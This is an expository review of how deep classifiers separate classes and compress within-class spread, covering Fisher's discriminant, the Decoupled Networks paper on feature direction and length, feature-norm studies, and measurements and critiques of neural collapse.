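# Class separation and within-class spread in deep classifiers, and the evidence from decoupled training

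## The two quantities and the claim about them

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Researchers who study trained classifiers tend to find that the network places different classes far apart in its internal space and examples of the same class close together. Some researchers describe these as two tasks, which the network does by different means and which an engineer could assign to different parts of the training procedure. Others see these as two descriptions of the same result.

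The usual network has two parts. Nearly all of its layers form the feature extractor, which turns an input x into a vector h(x) of p numbers, called the feature. The last layer is a linear classifier, which has a vector w_k and a number b_k for each of the C classes and computes the class's score, z_k = w_k·h + b_k. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe networks in these terms and note that traditional machine learning often used features that did not adapt to the data. A deep network learns the extractor and the classifier together. Since the classifier can only divide the feature space along flat boundaries, the extractor has to arrange the features so that these boundaries can separate the classes.

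Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. The most common loss for classification is cross-entropy. It first passes the scores through the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one and can serve as probabilities. The loss for one example is then −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Squared-error loss skips the softmax and adds up the squared differences between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Squared error reaches zero when the scores equal their targets and rises again if they overshoot, while cross-entropy keeps falling, without ever reaching zero, as the gap between the correct score and the others grows.

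### Separation and spread as covariances

The class mean μ_c is the average feature of all training examples of class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all examples. With equally many examples in each class, three matrices describe how the features lie:

- Σ_B, the between-class covariance, is the average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ.
- Σ_W, the within-class covariance, is the average over examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ.
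- Σ_T, the total covariance, is the average over examples of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ.

The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here tr Σ_B is the mean squared distance of the class means from the global mean, and tr Σ_W is the mean squared distance of the features from their own class mean.

The three matrices satisfy Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W. The course notes *Fisher's linear discriminant rule* derive this by splitting each deviation from the global mean into two steps, h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G), and multiplying out. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class. (Where classes differ in size, each class counts in proportion to its size.)

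The identity holds for any set of labelled points, even if the labels are random, so it cannot show that a network does two separate things. If anything, it suggests the opposite. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) standardises features so that every coordinate has variance 1, as common normalisation layers also do. This fixes tr Σ_T, so any increase in tr Σ_B is matched by an equal decrease in tr Σ_W, and either trace determines the other.

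For example, suppose three classes in the plane have means at distance 1 from the origin and 120° apart, and the features of each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis. Then Σ_B is half the identity matrix, with trace 1, and Σ_W is 0.04 times the identity, with trace 0.08. The class means are about 1.73 apart, so the boundary between two classes is more than four standard deviations from either mean, and errors are very rare if the scatter is roughly Gaussian.

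Papyan and colleagues compare spread with separation using tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only along directions in which the class means differ. For the example, this gives 0.16/3, or about 0.053. Spread in other directions does not affect the measure. If every class also varied widely around the same value along a third axis, tr Σ_W would increase but the measure would stay at 0.053. That is reasonable, since the classifier can ignore such an axis.

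| Arrangement | tr Σ_B | tr Σ_W | tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means at length 1, spread 0.2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.053 |
| The same with every feature doubled | 4 | 0.32 | 0.053 |
| Means at length 1, spread 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Means at length 2, spread 0.2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.013 |

Doubling every feature quadruples both traces, but a classifier with weight vectors half as long would produce the same scores. A small tr Σ_W therefore means little unless tr Σ_B is also known. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) makes this point against definitions that only require the within-class variance to go to zero, because the relative variance then goes to zero only if the class means also stay properly scaled and far apart. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), an earlier paper from the same line of work, measures the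 variance of a class relative to its distance from another class.

In the bottom half of the table, halving the spread and moving the means out to length 2 give results that differ only in overall scale, although the first looks like compression and the second like separation. If scale is ignored, pushing the means outwards and shrinking the classes are the same operation, at least in this symmetrical case. But shrinking the classes uniformly can't change the angles between their means. If two of the three means had started 40° apart, it would not have moved them to 120°. The distinction between the two jobs is therefore most meaningful when something fixes the scale, or when separation means the arrangement of the classes and not just their distance.

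### Fisher's criterion

Statisticians judged separation against spread long before deep networks. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, used the length and width of the sepals and petals of 50 iris plants from each of three species. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, recounts that Fisher looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that maximized the difference between species means relative to the standard deviations within species.

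For two classes, Weisstein's *Fisher's Criterion* gives the quantity to maximise as [aᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂)]² / (aᵀS_W a), where a is the direction onto which the data are projected, μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, and S_W is the sum of the two within-class scatter matrices. Rescaling a does not change this quantity, which is largest when a is proportional to S_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). This is the direction of the line joining the two means, tilted away from directions in which the classes scatter widely.

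With more classes the ratio becomes aᵀΣ_B a / aᵀΣ_W a, and the best directions are the leading eigenvectors of Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B. At most C − 1 of them are useful, because the centred class means sum to zero. For the irises the two eigenvalues are about 47.3 and 0.42, so the first direction accounts for nearly all the separation. Mardia reports that it alone misplaces only two of the 150 flowers. The direction of greatest overall variance, which doesn't depend on the labels, separates the species less cleanly.

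Fisher took the measurements as given and chose only the direction. Training a deep network also changes the measurements, which makes the two-job account possible. Zarka and colleagues track C⁻¹ tr(Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B), which is about 8.3 in the example above. They observe that a network can raise it by moving the class means apart without widening the classes, or by tightening each class without moving its mean. They attribute these two changes to different kinds of operation.

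The ratio is an imperfect guide to accuracy, however. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of their representations had a ratio of 13 and an error of 34.8%, while another, built from fixed wavelet filters, had a ratio of 12 and an error of 27.7%. A sum over directions can be large because a few classes are very far from the rest, and Fisher's ratio also gives some very different arrangements of class means the same value. Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer (2015) encountered the first problem in *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, when they trained networks on Fisher's criterion instead of cross-entropy. Training increased the largest eigenvalue by pushing apart classes that were already separate, at the expense of neighbouring ones, until the researchers changed the loss to work on the smallest eigenvalues. With the changed loss, the test error on the handwritten digits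 of MNIST was 0.29%, against 0.37% for cross-entropy with the same architecture and training set. On CIFAR-10 it was 7.29%, against about 7.1%. So a network can learn directly from the between-to-within ratio and do about as well, but this is little evidence on whether separation and spread can be decoupled, because the criterion combines them in one fraction.

Ordinary networks are more closely linked to Fisher's discriminant at the last layer. Papyan and colleagues restate a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe that, if the features stay fixed and the loss is squared error, the best linear classifier has Fisher's form with Σ_T in place of Σ_W. This result describes the classifier and doesn't explain why the extractor produces features with small Σ_W.

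### Three claims that often run together

"Deep classifiers separate classes and compress them" can mean that networks end up with both properties after ordinary training, that the loss contains one term rewarding separation and another rewarding low spread, or that one can train for the two separately and lose no accuracy. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and they need different evidence.

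One can test the claim about outcomes by training networks in the usual way and recording Σ_B and Σ_W as training proceeds. Papyan and colleagues did this for image classifiers and found that the relative spread kept falling after the training error had reached zero, which is part of the pattern they named neural collapse. Accurate networks whose relative spread stayed high would be evidence against the claim. The claim would also be much weaker if the pattern held only for the training images.

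Such measurements do not show which terms the loss contains, because a loss can produce a geometry without having a term for it. Das and Chaudhuri (2019), in *On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, stress that cross-entropy comes from maximising likelihood and, unlike Fisher's method, does not directly maximise separation. They nevertheless derive a lower bound on the probability that two examples of different classes lie further apart than two examples of the same class, and the bound rises as the loss falls. The derivation needs strong assumptions, including that the differences between class vectors behave like random Gaussian numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the orderly class vectors that Papyan and colleagues measured. Still, it shows how low loss could accompany good geometry without separate terms for separation and spread.

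The claim about the loss requires writing it as a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the class means or class vectors and another that depends only on the scatter around them. The obvious split of cross-entropy, −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), doesn't do this. Averaged over a class, −z_y depends only on the class mean, because the deviations cancel, but the logarithm depends on both the mean and the scatter. The logarithm is a convex function of the feature, so for a fixed classifier and fixed means, more scatter can only raise the average loss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, describe cross-entropy as coupling the two objectives, which seems accurate.

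Cross-entropy also depends on the length of the features, which is neither of the two quantities. Suppose that in the three-class example the class vectors equal the class means and the biases are zero. A feature exactly at its class mean has a loss of about 0.37. Doubling every feature lowers this to about 0.09 without changing the relative spread. Removing the scatter entirely, at the original scale, would lower the average loss by only about 0.014, so the easiest way to reduce cross-entropy in this example is to make the features longer.

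The evidence for the claim about method comes from matched comparisons, which keep the architecture, data and tuning effort the same and change only the coupling between the objectives. The most recent example, *ProtoSeam* (Lampel, Klein and Sager, 2026), stops the classification loss from reaching the feature extractor and reports test accuracy up to six percentage points above matched end-to-end controls.

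If a network does well when the two objectives are trained separately, it does not follow that ordinary training also optimizes two separate objectives. The result shows that separate training is sufficient to produce an accurate classifier, but many other methods may be too. Lampel and colleagues describe their loss as promoting from the start a geometry similar to the one that ordinary training reaches late, so the training process differs even where the final geometry is similar.

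Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, provide a case where the training path clearly mattered, though they decoupled layers rather than separation and spread. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then trained the same architecture with a separate loss for each block of layers and no gradient passing between blocks. Both networks ended with features that a linear classifier could separate perfectly on the training images, so that measure alone would not distinguish them. Separability grew gradually with depth in the ordinary network, but in the block-by-block network it jumped in the early layers and then stopped improving. Test accuracy was 94.8% for the ordinary network and 89.9% for the block-by-block one. Retraining the later layers end-to-end recovered less than one point, which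 suggests that the early layers had already discarded useful information.

A loss of accuracy under a decoupled method also doesn't rule out that separating classes and reducing within-class spread are two distinct processes in ordinary networks. The cause may be a poor choice of loss function or a hard optimisation problem. Evidence on how ordinary networks work has to come from ordinary training. It would need to show whether separation and spread change at different times or in different layers, and whether either can be changed without changing the other.

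## Direction and length of features: Decoupled Networks (2018)

*Decoupled Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an early version of the two-job account. It calls the features of ordinary convolutional networks "naturally decoupled", with a feature's direction representing its class and its length representing variation within that class. The paper redesigns the network's basic operation to match this separation.

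Liu and colleagues' evidence is a plot of features from a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The feature layer had only two outputs, so each image became a point in the plane. The ten digits form ten clusters that stretch outwards from the origin. The angle of a point shows which digit it is, and images of the same digit lie at different distances from the origin. Liu and colleagues take the angle to represent "semantic difference" and the length to represent "intra-class variation", and add that a longer feature means a more confident prediction.

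Part of this follows from the classifier. If the biases are zero, the score of class k is ‖w_k‖‖h‖cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the feature and the class vector. Doubling the feature doubles every score, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. In any network with such a classifier, the feature's direction therefore determines the predicted class, and its length affects only the confidence.

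Using two-dimensional features also exaggerates the effect. Ten class vectors spread evenly around a circle are 36° apart, so when a feature points exactly along its own class vector, its score for that class exceeds the next-highest score by only ‖w‖‖h‖(1 − cos 36°), or about 0.19‖w‖‖h‖. In the simplex arrangement, which needs nine dimensions for ten classes, the gap would be 1.11‖w‖‖h‖. Features in the plane therefore have to be nearly six times as long to produce the same gap. Since cross-entropy loss falls as the gap grows, one would expect long clusters in two dimensions, whether or not they also appear in a network with hundreds of feature dimensions.

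### Splitting the inner product

A convolutional layer compares a kernel w, a small set of learned weights, with each patch x of its input. It usually does this with the inner product, w·x = ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ. A long patch that matches the kernel poorly can therefore give the same output as a short patch that matches it well. Liu and colleagues replace the inner product with h(‖w‖,‖x‖)·g(θ), where h is a function of the two lengths and g is a function of the angle. Ordinary convolution is the case h = ‖w‖‖x‖ and g = cos θ. In most of their versions, h ignores the length of the kernel, which gives all kernels equal importance.

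Three of their operators show the range of choices:

- SphereConv sets h to a constant α, so the length of the patch has no effect. It comes from *Deep Hyperspherical Learning* (2017), an earlier paper with the same first author.
- BallConv uses h = α·min(‖x‖, ρ)/ρ. The output grows with the length of the patch up to a radius ρ and then levels off.
- LinearConv uses h = α‖x‖, which has no upper limit.

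For example, take the kernel w = (2, 0), with α = 1, ρ = 2 and g = cos θ:

| Patch | Length | cos θ | Ordinary | SphereConv | BallConv | LinearConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

SphereConv gives the faint patch in the first row as much weight as the strong one in the second, which is a weakness if faint patches are mostly noise. BallConv corrects this. TanhConv is a smooth version of BallConv, and SegConv lets the output grow at one rate below the radius and at another above it. The angular function can also change, for example to the squared cosine with its sign kept, which makes the layer nonlinear even without the usual ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero.

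The operators act on patches in every convolutional layer, while the plot shows features of whole images just before the classifier. A patch in an early layer may show only an edge or some sky, and it has no class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they redefine semantic difference as the similarity between patch and kernel, and intra-class variation as the "energy" of the two. Under these definitions, the operators separate match from strength, which is sensible to try, but whether they succeed no longer tests a claim about classes.

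### Accuracy and convergence

The main comparisons use CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With a 32-layer residual network (a network with shortcut connections between layers), ordinary convolution had a test error of 26.69% and every decoupled operator did better, most of them by about five points. Liu and colleagues trained these networks with the optimiser Adam. In an appendix they repeated the experiment with stochastic gradient descent, and most of the advantage disappeared:

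| Operator, with g = cos θ | Error with Adam (%) | Error with gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 26.69 | 21.55 |
| SphereConv | 21.44 | 21.61 |
| BallConv | 21.12 | 21.25 |
| LinearConv | 22.17 | 21.25 |
| SegConv | 20.91 | 20.61 |

LinearConv with the squared cosine gave the best result with gradient descent, 20.54%, so about one point of improvement remains. Most of the large gap in the main comparison came from a weak baseline.

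LinearConv with the plain cosine is a useful control because it barely decouples length from angle. It differs from ordinary convolution only in that every kernel has length 1, so its output is still the patch length times the cosine. In a plain nine-layer network with ReLU, it had the lowest error of all the operators with a plain cosine, 24.81% against 26.01% for ordinary convolution. SphereConv, which removes patch length, had 26.00%. In that experiment, normalising the kernels helped more than treating length and angle differently.

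The decoupled networks also differed in training, using a penalty that keeps kernels orthogonal to each other and a step called weight projection that regularly resets the kernels to length 1. Without the reset, kernels can grow long, which slows learning because the gradient with respect to a normalised kernel shrinks as 1/‖w‖. For TanhConv on CIFAR-100, weight projection alone lowered the error from 23.09% to 21.17%, more than the whole gain from decoupling in the gradient-descent table.

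*Decoupled Networks* also reports results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where error is how often the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses. With a standard 18-layer residual network, the error was 12.63% for ordinary convolution, 12.68% for SphereConv, 12.47% for TanhConv and 11.99% for LinearConv. The three decoupled networks started from the weights of an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, because decoupled networks sometimes got stuck in poor solutions on large datasets. With a modified architecture, they could train from scratch, and their error was between 11.10% and 11.55%, compared with 12.10% for ordinary convolution.

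The most informative results come from training the modified network without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training and often makes deep networks trainable. Ordinary convolution and LinearConv failed to converge, while SphereConv and TanhConv, the operators with bounded outputs, converged with errors of 13.30% and 12.79%. This fits the argument, which the paper takes from *Deep Hyperspherical Learning*, that bounded outputs improve the conditioning of the optimisation problem and keep the variance of each layer's output small. The argument needs no assumption about classes or within-class spread. Bounded outputs aren't always needed for convergence, though, since a smaller network did train on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation using ordinary convolution (35.30% error), and LinearConv improved on it (31.76%).

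### Robustness to adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The one-step attack FGSM shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and BIM repeats smaller steps of the same kind. In the white-box setting the attacker uses the gradients of the target network itself. In the black-box setting the attacker makes the images with a separate ordinary network and tries them on the target. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for nine-layer networks with normal training:

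| Attack | Ordinary | SphereConv | BallConv | TanhConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35% | 88.58% | 91.13% | 91.45% |
| FGSM, white-box | 18.82% | 43.64% | 50.47% | 52.60% |
| BIM, white-box | 8.67% | 8.89% | 7.74% | 10.18% |
| FGSM, black-box | 50.90% | 56.71% | 49.50% | 50.61% |
| BIM, black-box | 36.22% | 43.10% | 27.48% | 29.06% |

The large gains against white-box FGSM nearly disappear when the attacker takes several steps. For BallConv and TanhConv, black-box FGSM also did slightly more damage than white-box FGSM, even though an attacker with access to the target's gradients should do more damage than one without. The gradients of these networks probably mislead a one-step attack, so the networks are less robust than the second row suggests.

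The evidence for SphereConv is better. It also did well against the black-box attacks, and after training that included FGSM images, it had 35.07% accuracy under white-box BIM, compared with 7.96% for the ordinary network. But after the same training, it was slightly worse than the ordinary network under both black-box attacks. The paper again attributes robustness to boundedness, which limits how much a layer's output can change when its input changes a little.

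### Length and within-class spread

Even at the last layer, feature length is a poor measure of spread around a class mean. Suppose all features of a class have length 10, with half pointing 10° to one side of the class mean and half 10° to the other. Their length doesn't vary, but their mean squared distance from the class mean is about 3.0. If the features instead lie on a single ray, half at length 9 and half at length 11, the mean squared distance is 1. Within-class spread has a part along the mean and a part across it, and only the part along the mean appears as variation in length. Class separation and much of the within-class spread are therefore angular. Liu's later loss, the hyperspherical uniformity gap, measures both on a sphere of fixed radius.

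The picture of classes as rays can be exact under strong assumptions. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, study a two-layer network that starts from very small weights. They assume that any two inputs of the same class have a positive inner product and any two of different classes have a negative one. They prove that the features of each class converge to a single direction and that the directions of different classes are orthogonal. Lengths within a class can still differ, because the length of a feature depends on the projection of its input onto the direction that best separates its class from the origin. In the proof, the classes become orthogonal early in training, and the features within each class line up later.

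On three MNIST digits, which roughly satisfy the assumption, three directions captured the trained features with an error of about 0.2%, compared with 61% for the raw pixels. Because the angular spread has already gone, the remaining spread is in length, and it disappears if a normalisation layer gives all features the same length. Min and colleagues suggest that normalisation may play this role in deeper networks too. They found that features in an 18-layer residual network lined up more closely when they inserted such a layer.

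Liu himself helped test the original reading on ordinary networks in *Angular Visual Hardness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which describes the reading as a conjecture and calls it "partially incorrect". They used ImageNet photographs for which earlier researchers had recorded how often people picked each image as an example of its class. If length expresses confidence within a class, images that people find clear should have longer features. For a 50-layer residual network, the rank correlation between length and human selection was 0.0017, effectively zero. A score based on the angle to the correct class vector, relative to the angles to all class vectors, had a correlation of 0.36 in absolute value. The 2018 reading had linked an image's clarity within its class to length, but in this test it was related to the angle.

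Chen and colleagues also tracked angles and lengths over 90 passes through the training data. The angular score stopped improving early, while length kept growing and rose sharply after the first cut in the learning rate. They suggest that training with cross-entropy first improves the angles, and that once an example is correctly classified, lengthening its feature is an easier way to lower the loss. This is some evidence that ordinary training has two phases, one of angle and one of length. It doesn't show whether separation and scatter improve at different times, because a better angle to the correct class vector can come from better separation, less scatter, or both.

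### What length measures

Length does carry information in some networks. In face recognition, *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) reports that cross-entropy lengthens the features of easy images and neglects the hard ones. Chen and colleagues saw a similar gap in length in two older architectures, AlexNet and VGG, but little in networks with shortcut connections. In *MagFace* (2021), Meng, Zhao and colleagues designed a loss that makes length a measure of how recognisable a face is, which shows that length can hold this information when a network is trained for it. *FunFace* (2026) finds that length is related to visual quality, but that faces with long features vary widely in how useful they are for recognition.

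The clearest account of why length might track confidence comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Many such methods compare features only by cosine, so length has no effect on the loss. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that length still changes because the gradient is perpendicular to the feature. The old feature and the gradient step form the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and the new feature is the hypotenuse, so each step makes the feature longer. Images of kinds that are common in the training data receive more of these steps in similar directions, and their features end up longer.

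In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced shorter features for CIFAR-100 images than for CIFAR-10 images. Longer features went with higher accuracy, and people agreed more about the labels of images with long features. This last result conflicts with the zero correlation that Chen and colleagues found on ImageNet, but the two studies used different networks, losses and datasets, and Chen and colleagues had rescaled lengths within each class. Draganov and colleagues argue that length mostly reflects how familiar an image is to the network.

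When detecting unfamiliar images, the role of feature length depends on the model and the dataset. *GEODE* (2026) finds that the lengths of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 features overlap after ordinary training, and uses a special loss to separate them. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that unfamiliar images can have short or long features depending on the model. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that direction is often enough on CIFAR-10, where removing length almost entirely helps, while on ImageNet length adds useful detail. *FedLAS* (2026) uses the sum of the absolute feature values as a sign of confidence that doesn't depend on the class.

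Outside classification, *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) compares search systems that keep the length of a document's vector with ones that discard it. Keeping the length helped when fine-tuning models already trained for search. On a benchmark of reasoning-heavy queries, it raised one model's score to 12.7, from 7.4 with cosine similarity, which ignores length. Cosine similarity was usually better for randomly initialised models, so the useful information in length had to come from earlier training.

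Average feature length can rise or fall as classes tighten. Chen and colleagues saw it grow throughout cross-entropy training. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) switched networks from cross-entropy to squared error partway through training, and average length then fell as the relative within-class spread shrank. For a given architecture and dataset, the length at which spread crossed a fixed threshold varied by less than 8%. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, their length returned to the same value.

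## Measurements of trained networks: neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues gave the name neural collapse to a pattern in a network's features, class means and class vectors. The pattern appears in the terminal phase of training, their term for the period when the network already classifies nearly every training image correctly.

They used seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and a subset of ImageNet with 600 images per class. On each dataset they trained networks from three families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, with cross-entropy and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. For each family they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, for a total of 480 networks. They kept the network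 with the lowest test error at the last pass for each pairing of dataset and family, so the published curves describe 21 networks. The terminal phase began at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because the networks never fit some mislabelled images.

### The four properties

Let m_c = μ_c − μ_G be a class mean measured from the global mean. Papyan and colleagues report four tendencies as training continues:

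- **NC1, variability collapse.** Σ_W → 0, so the features of each class shrink to their mean.
- **NC2, simplex arrangement.** The lengths ‖m_c‖ become equal, and the cosine between m_c and m_c′ approaches −1/(C−1) for every pair of classes.
- **NC3, self-duality.** Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where W holds the class vectors, M holds the m_c, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each class vector ends up pointing along its class mean.
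- **NC4, nearest class mean.** The class with the highest score w_c·h + b_c becomes the class whose mean lies nearest to h.

The value −1/(C−1) comes from the centring. The m_c sum to zero, so if they all have length r and every pair has cosine q, then

0 = ‖Σ m_c‖² = C r² + C(C−1) r² q,

which gives q = −1/(C−1). No C vectors of equal length can have every pair at a lower cosine, because the squared length of their sum would be negative. The angle is 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.06° for 1,000.

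Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the same calculation fixes the average cosine at −1/(C−1) for any centred vectors of equal length. For example, four vectors pointing north, east, south and west each have cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the others, which average −1/3, the simplex value for four classes. A simplex can therefore be identified only from the variation between pairs. Papyan and colleagues measured this variation using the standard deviation of the cosines and the average of |cosine + 1/(C−1)|, which is 0 for a simplex and 0.44 for the compass points.

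They measured NC1 by the relative spread tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C and NC3 by the squared distance between the two rescaled matrices. They measured NC4 by the share of test images on which the classifier and the nearest-mean rule disagree. All these measures fell during training.

NC3 and NC4 add little that is independent. If Σ_W is zero and the means form a simplex, the best squared-error classifier for those features has class vectors proportional to the m_c. The nearest-mean rule then follows from

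‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2 m_c·(h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last when the m_c have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest m_c·(h − μ_G). Papyan and colleagues prove the same for the classifier with the widest margin, which cross-entropy training approaches when the features are fixed and separable. The two findings left to explain are the low spread within classes and the wide, even separation between them.

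### Easy and hard datasets

The extent of the collapse depended heavily on the dataset. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read the relative spread off the published curves for one network family. It was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet.

Classes need not overlap when the relative spread is 1. If the means form a simplex and the scatter has standard deviation σ in every direction, two class means are √(2(C−1))σ apart at that spread, which is 4.2σ for ten classes and 45σ for 1,000. Real scatter is probably wider in the direction of similar classes, but the distance between means still helps explain how the ImageNet networks could fit 99.6% of their training images without much collapse.

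Ordinary ImageNet training also leaves a lot of spread within classes. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the index R² = 1 − d_within/d_total, where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average over all images. For classes of equal size, R² is the share of the variance of unit-length features that lies between classes. In 50-layer residual networks trained with cross-entropy, R² was 0.349 on the training images, so about 65% of the variance was still within classes. R² also peaked early in training and then fell, whereas under neural collapse it would rise toward 1.

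Zhu and colleagues divide the typical distance of features from their class mean by the length of that mean. The average ratio is 0.00075 on MNIST and 0.3285 on ImageNet, a figure they take from Cui and colleagues' *Classes Are Not Equal* (2024). These ratios are not comparable with the relative spread above, because they use the mean's length from the origin rather than its distance from the global mean. A component shared by all classes lengthens every mean without separating the classes, so the ratio can understate the spread. But the difference between the two datasets is too large for this to explain.

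Spread on ImageNet is also larger in the classes that networks often get wrong. Accuracy for a 50-layer residual network ranges from 16% to 100% across classes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to the difficulty of the task, early stopping and data augmentation. All three are plausible, but we can't tell their effects apart by comparing MNIST with ImageNet.

Training length seems to matter in smaller problems too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps in a 50-layer residual network trained on two photograph datasets or in the language model BERT trained on two text datasets.

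Long training still produces collapse in simple networks. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers on squared error for 300 passes. The table gives values before and after training, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | Relative spread | Distance from simplex |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 |
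| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 |

Within-class spread almost disappeared while the class means were still some distance from forming a simplex, so one property can be more complete than the other. The remaining scatter was irregular. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class into random halves and compared the patterns of correlation between units. The patterns differed between halves 14 to 242 times more after training than before, although units that never fired for some classes explain part of this increase.

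### Collapse on test images

Papyan and colleagues suggest that collapse helps networks generalise to new images. Between the start of the terminal phase and the last pass, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, and the median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for two of the three ImageNet networks, in one case from 65.04% to 62.38%. The comparison also favours the last pass, because Papyan and colleagues chose the networks for low test error at that point.

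Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that almost all the evidence comes from training images. They distinguish three kinds of collapse, each of which must occur for every size of training set as training time goes to infinity:

- **Train collapse:** all training images of a class converge to one point.
- **Weak test collapse:** every new image converges to one of C points, possibly the wrong one.
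- **Strong test collapse:** every new image converges to the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse is practically impossible, because even a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since added layers could replace each feature with a code for the predicted class. But Hui and colleagues did not expect ordinary training to produce it.

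In one study, researchers trained three architectures on each of five datasets for 80,000 steps. They divided the average squared distance of image features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. This ratio usually approached zero on training images, though not always on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. It never became negligible on test images. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, spread fell on test images and rose on training images. They acknowledge that the rise may only reflect unfinished training, since they stopped at a fixed loss.

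Some spread on test images is unavoidable if the network makes mistakes. Suppose a ten-class network has 10% test error and places every test image on one of the ten corners of a simplex. The misplaced images alone would give a ratio of about 0.25. Hui and colleagues therefore caution against treating the link between lower test spread and better accuracy as causal. Their ratio also counts scatter in directions that the classifier ignores, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean poor classification.

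*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* considers how collapse carries over to new samples. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the within-class variance of the training set differs from that of the whole population by at most order 1/√n_c, where n_c is the number of training images in the class. This bound shrinks as data increases but allows a large gap for any particular training set, so it doesn't contradict Hui and colleagues, who hold the amount of data fixed and let training time grow.

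### Transfer to new classes

If all images of a class have the same feature, the feature can't show how they differ. Hui and colleagues illustrate this by grouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two superclasses of five, animals and objects. A network trained on these superclasses, with complete test collapse, would map every image to one of two points, and no classifier using those features could exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes.

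Real networks do not collapse this far on test images, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained a network to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved version (trained all its layers further) on the eight original classes. Versions with more collapse on the training images ended with lower accuracy. The same happened when they trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones and then fine-tuned it on all ten digits. But the more collapsed versions had also trained for longer, so collapse may not be the cause, and the digit test used only 100 images.

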